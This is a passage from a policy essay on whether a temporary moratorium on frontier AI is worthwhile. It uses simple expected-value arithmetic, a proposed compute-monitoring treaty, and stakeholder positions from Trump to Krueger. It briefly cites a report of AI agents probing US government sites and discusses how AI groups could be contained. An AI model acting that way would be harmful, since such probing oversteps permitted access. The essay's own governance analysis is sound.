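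Scher and colleagues doubt that a short pause would be enough, and think even five years might not be long enough to solve alignment. Some companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough, and that systems that are capable enough may not be safe to rely on. They suggest that the halt should end only after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment-related problems.

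If they are right, a moratorium of a few months can't make superintelligence safe. But a temporary moratorium has a smaller purpose, which is to give assessors time to find out whether, for example, limiting the size of agent groups prevents a particular kind of attack. Assessors might manage that in a few months even if alignment takes decades.

There is still little evidence that they would. When OpenAI resumed training after its summer pause, it had better containment but no new way to test how groups of agents behave. Suppose the developer in the example waits one period, and there is a probability *q* that a perfect assessment is ready by then. If the assessment is not ready and the moratorium simply runs out, the developer may deploy anyway, which is worth −5. Waiting is then better than deploying at once only if

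9*q* − 5 × (1 − *q*) > 5

This requires *q* to exceed 71%. If the system stays off whenever the assessment fails to arrive, the requirement is only 9*q* > 5, or about 56%. Letting a moratorium lapse protects developers against an indefinite delay, but regulators then need to be more confident of finding an answer before they start.

### Premise 4: the pause will hold

A pause may also fail because other people carry on. Suppose that while one developer waits, others deploy similar systems and cause a share *d* of the expected harm anyway. The expected harm was 15, so with a perfect assessment waiting is worth

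9 − 15*d*

This exceeds 5 only if *d* is less than 4/15, or about 27%. If the assessment catches 90% of dangerous systems instead of all of them, the limit falls below 20%.

The calculation leaves out the benefits that rivals' systems provide. If other developers supply the same share *d* of the first period's benefits, waiting is worth 9 + 10*d* − 15*d* to the world, and the limit rises to 80%. A government that cares mainly about its own country's companies will use a limit closer to 27%, because it counts its share of the harm but not its rivals' profits. National governments therefore have more reason to fear displacement than people who weigh the effects on the whole world.

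President Trump told reporters in September that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Later that month he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Congress is unlikely to overrule him soon. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes it as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

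However, Trump has not rejected every form of cooperation. Condon adds that Trump and President Xi agreed that week to share information on AI dangers. Amodei notes that the two governments are setting up a hotline for reporting incidents, and that a White House accord on AI supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but argued that the situation requires practical solutions.

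China is pursuing its own system of AI governance, and its experts have reasons to distrust American talk of a slowdown. Several told the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Both outlets are state media, so the interviews are not a neutral sample of Chinese opinion. But the suspicion has some basis. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and credits American export controls with protecting their advantage in computing power. Amodei's pacing plan keeps those controls. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why China should accept a pause whose sponsors also want to keep China behind.

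A country can sometimes pause without an agreement with its rivals, because a rival that is far enough behind cannot immediately take up the paused activity. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

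By these estimates, the United States could stop training its most advanced models for 60 days and still be ahead, although several consecutive pauses would use up its lead. That lead would not help if the danger came from a new way of running existing models. Anyone with a downloaded model and enough chips can connect a thousand agents today. A moratorium on large groups of agents would therefore be only partly effective from the start, even if every leading developer obeyed it. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is one reason they want defences that do not depend on controlling who has them.

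A longer or international pause would also need verification. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips, because remote checks are not yet reliable enough.

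Even this would not be enough if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. After five years the reduction would be 243-fold, so 16 chips could do work that once needed about 3,900. The treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well. Its drafters believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make violations easier to detect.

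Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty assumes major advances need large amounts of training compute. A new method that needed much less, or that made better use of inference, could defeat the treaty with little warning. A paradigm shift could thus break a moratorium's enforcement in the same way it breaks a safety test. The treaty would also let people keep running existing models, so it would not stop them from connecting large groups of agents. Controlling that would require more intrusive inspections.

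Within one country, regulators could ask evaluators inside the companies to check that a pause was real. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political commentator Dave Karpf (2026) says he does not trust Amodei's version of this. He points out that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. Evaluators who worked beside much better-paid Anthropic staff would be tempted to apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks their relationship with the company would resemble that of the auditor Arthur Andersen with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

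Amodei has since proposed that legislation should require embedded evaluators, which answers part of this criticism. But Karpf is mainly concerned with who should write the rules, and he thinks Amodei has consistently favoured rules that benefit Anthropic. The digital rights group Fight for the Future takes a similar view in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), where its director, Evan Greer, calls for strict regulation on the grounds that the industry cannot regulate itself. Neither Karpf nor Greer denies that AI is dangerous. They object to a pause that companies design and supervise themselves, and their objections would apply much less to one that a public regulator ordered.

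### Premise 5: the costs are bounded because the pause ends

The most obvious drawback of a moratorium is that it would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI will save many lives each year, even a short delay could lead to deaths. But the harm from a short pause is easy to exaggerate, because patients could still benefit from existing models. Kapoor and colleagues also point to the argument that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, are the main obstacle to new cures. If so, a two-month pause in training new models would delay most treatments by much less than two months.

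In the example above, waiting one period sacrifices a large share of the benefits, because a period is half of the system's useful life. Suppose instead that the system will be useful for a year and that its benefits, which total 20, arrive evenly. The table shows the conditions under which waits of different lengths would be better than deploying at once. The last column assumes a perfect assessment and leaves out the benefits of rivals' systems.

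| Length of wait | Dangerous systems the assessment must catch | Harm that others may cause anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | More than 25% | Less than 67% |
| 4 months | More than 49% | Less than 47% |
| 6 months | More than 71% | Less than 27% |

The AI moratorium suggested earlier would last two months, or four with its single extension, while the 2023 signatories wanted six. A two-month pause can be worthwhile even if the new test misses most dangerous systems, but it leaves less time to develop that test. After about eight and a half months, waiting is no longer worthwhile even with a perfect test and no displacement, unless the benefits include what people learn about later systems.

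A pause could also help the companies that are already ahead. Sacks was already making this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks does not mind if Anthropic and OpenAI slow down. According to Constantin, he told them that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to build it. But he opposes two things they want in return: an antitrust waiver, which he thinks would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability.

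In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column in The Patriot Post, Erick Erickson argues that an audit costs roughly the same for any company, so a large one can absorb the expense and a start-up may not be able to. He adds that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote most of the column.

This argument is stronger against permanent approval rules than against a temporary moratorium. A moratorium on frontier training restricts the leaders most, because they are the ones doing it, and gives smaller companies time to catch up. The risk of capture comes mainly from the conditions for ending the moratorium. If only companies with large safety departments could pass the replacement test, the leaders would resume first and might keep an advantage long after the moratorium ended. A regulator could reduce this effect by publishing the test and paying for small companies to take it.

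Emergency powers may do more lasting damage. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was unexplained, so outsiders could not judge it, and an international halt would require much broader powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the systems for monitoring chips and researchers. They reply that continuing on the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people could control a superintelligence and might gain unrivalled power from it. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and would give its controllers that much power. People who doubt either claim have little reason to accept the monitoring. A two-month order with court review carries much less risk, as long as officials cannot easily renew it.

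The strongest objection to this premise is that the pause might not end. The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted more than three years, and Europe approved no new genetically modified crops for more than five. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but warn that preserving the status quo can become a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

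The conditions in the civil society statement make this risk fairly clear. Testers might meet the condition on independent assessment by developing better methods. But laws on executives' criminal liability and worldwide human rights standards depend on politics and could take decades. The signatories may think these reforms are worth the wait, particularly since they also worry about harms AI already causes, such as fraud and surveillance. But they cannot then argue that the moratorium's drawbacks are limited. Krueger does not make that argument, since someone who expects human extinction will accept almost any delay.

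### Where the parties disagree

The table gives each party's proposal and the premise that best explains its position. Assigning a single premise to each is a simplification.

| Party | Proposal | Premise that divides it from supporters of a temporary moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 signatories | Stop training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | None |
| Civil society groups | Global halt until governments pass major reforms | 5: they accept costs with no clear limit |
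| Krueger | Indefinite global halt | 3: he does not expect a short pause to be enough |
| Amodei | Slower progress without a general halt | 4: he thinks authoritarian states would continue |
| Karpf | Rules that the government writes and enforces | 4: he does not trust companies to police themselves |
| Sacks | Voluntary slowing, with product liability | 2: he thinks the fears are overblown |
| Trump | No slowdown | 2 and 4: he doubts the danger and wants to stay ahead of China |
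| Kapoor and colleagues | Resilience and reform of institutions | 4: they expect capable models to stay widely available |

Krueger and Sacks disagree most about how likely a catastrophe is, and changing the terms of a moratorium would not bring them to agree. Amodei is much closer to Krueger on the danger, but he believes that developers can make AI safe while they continue to build it, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The dispute with Karpf, and with Kapoor and his colleagues, is mostly about whether a pause would work, which depends on who enforces it and whether the paused activity needs a frontier model at all.
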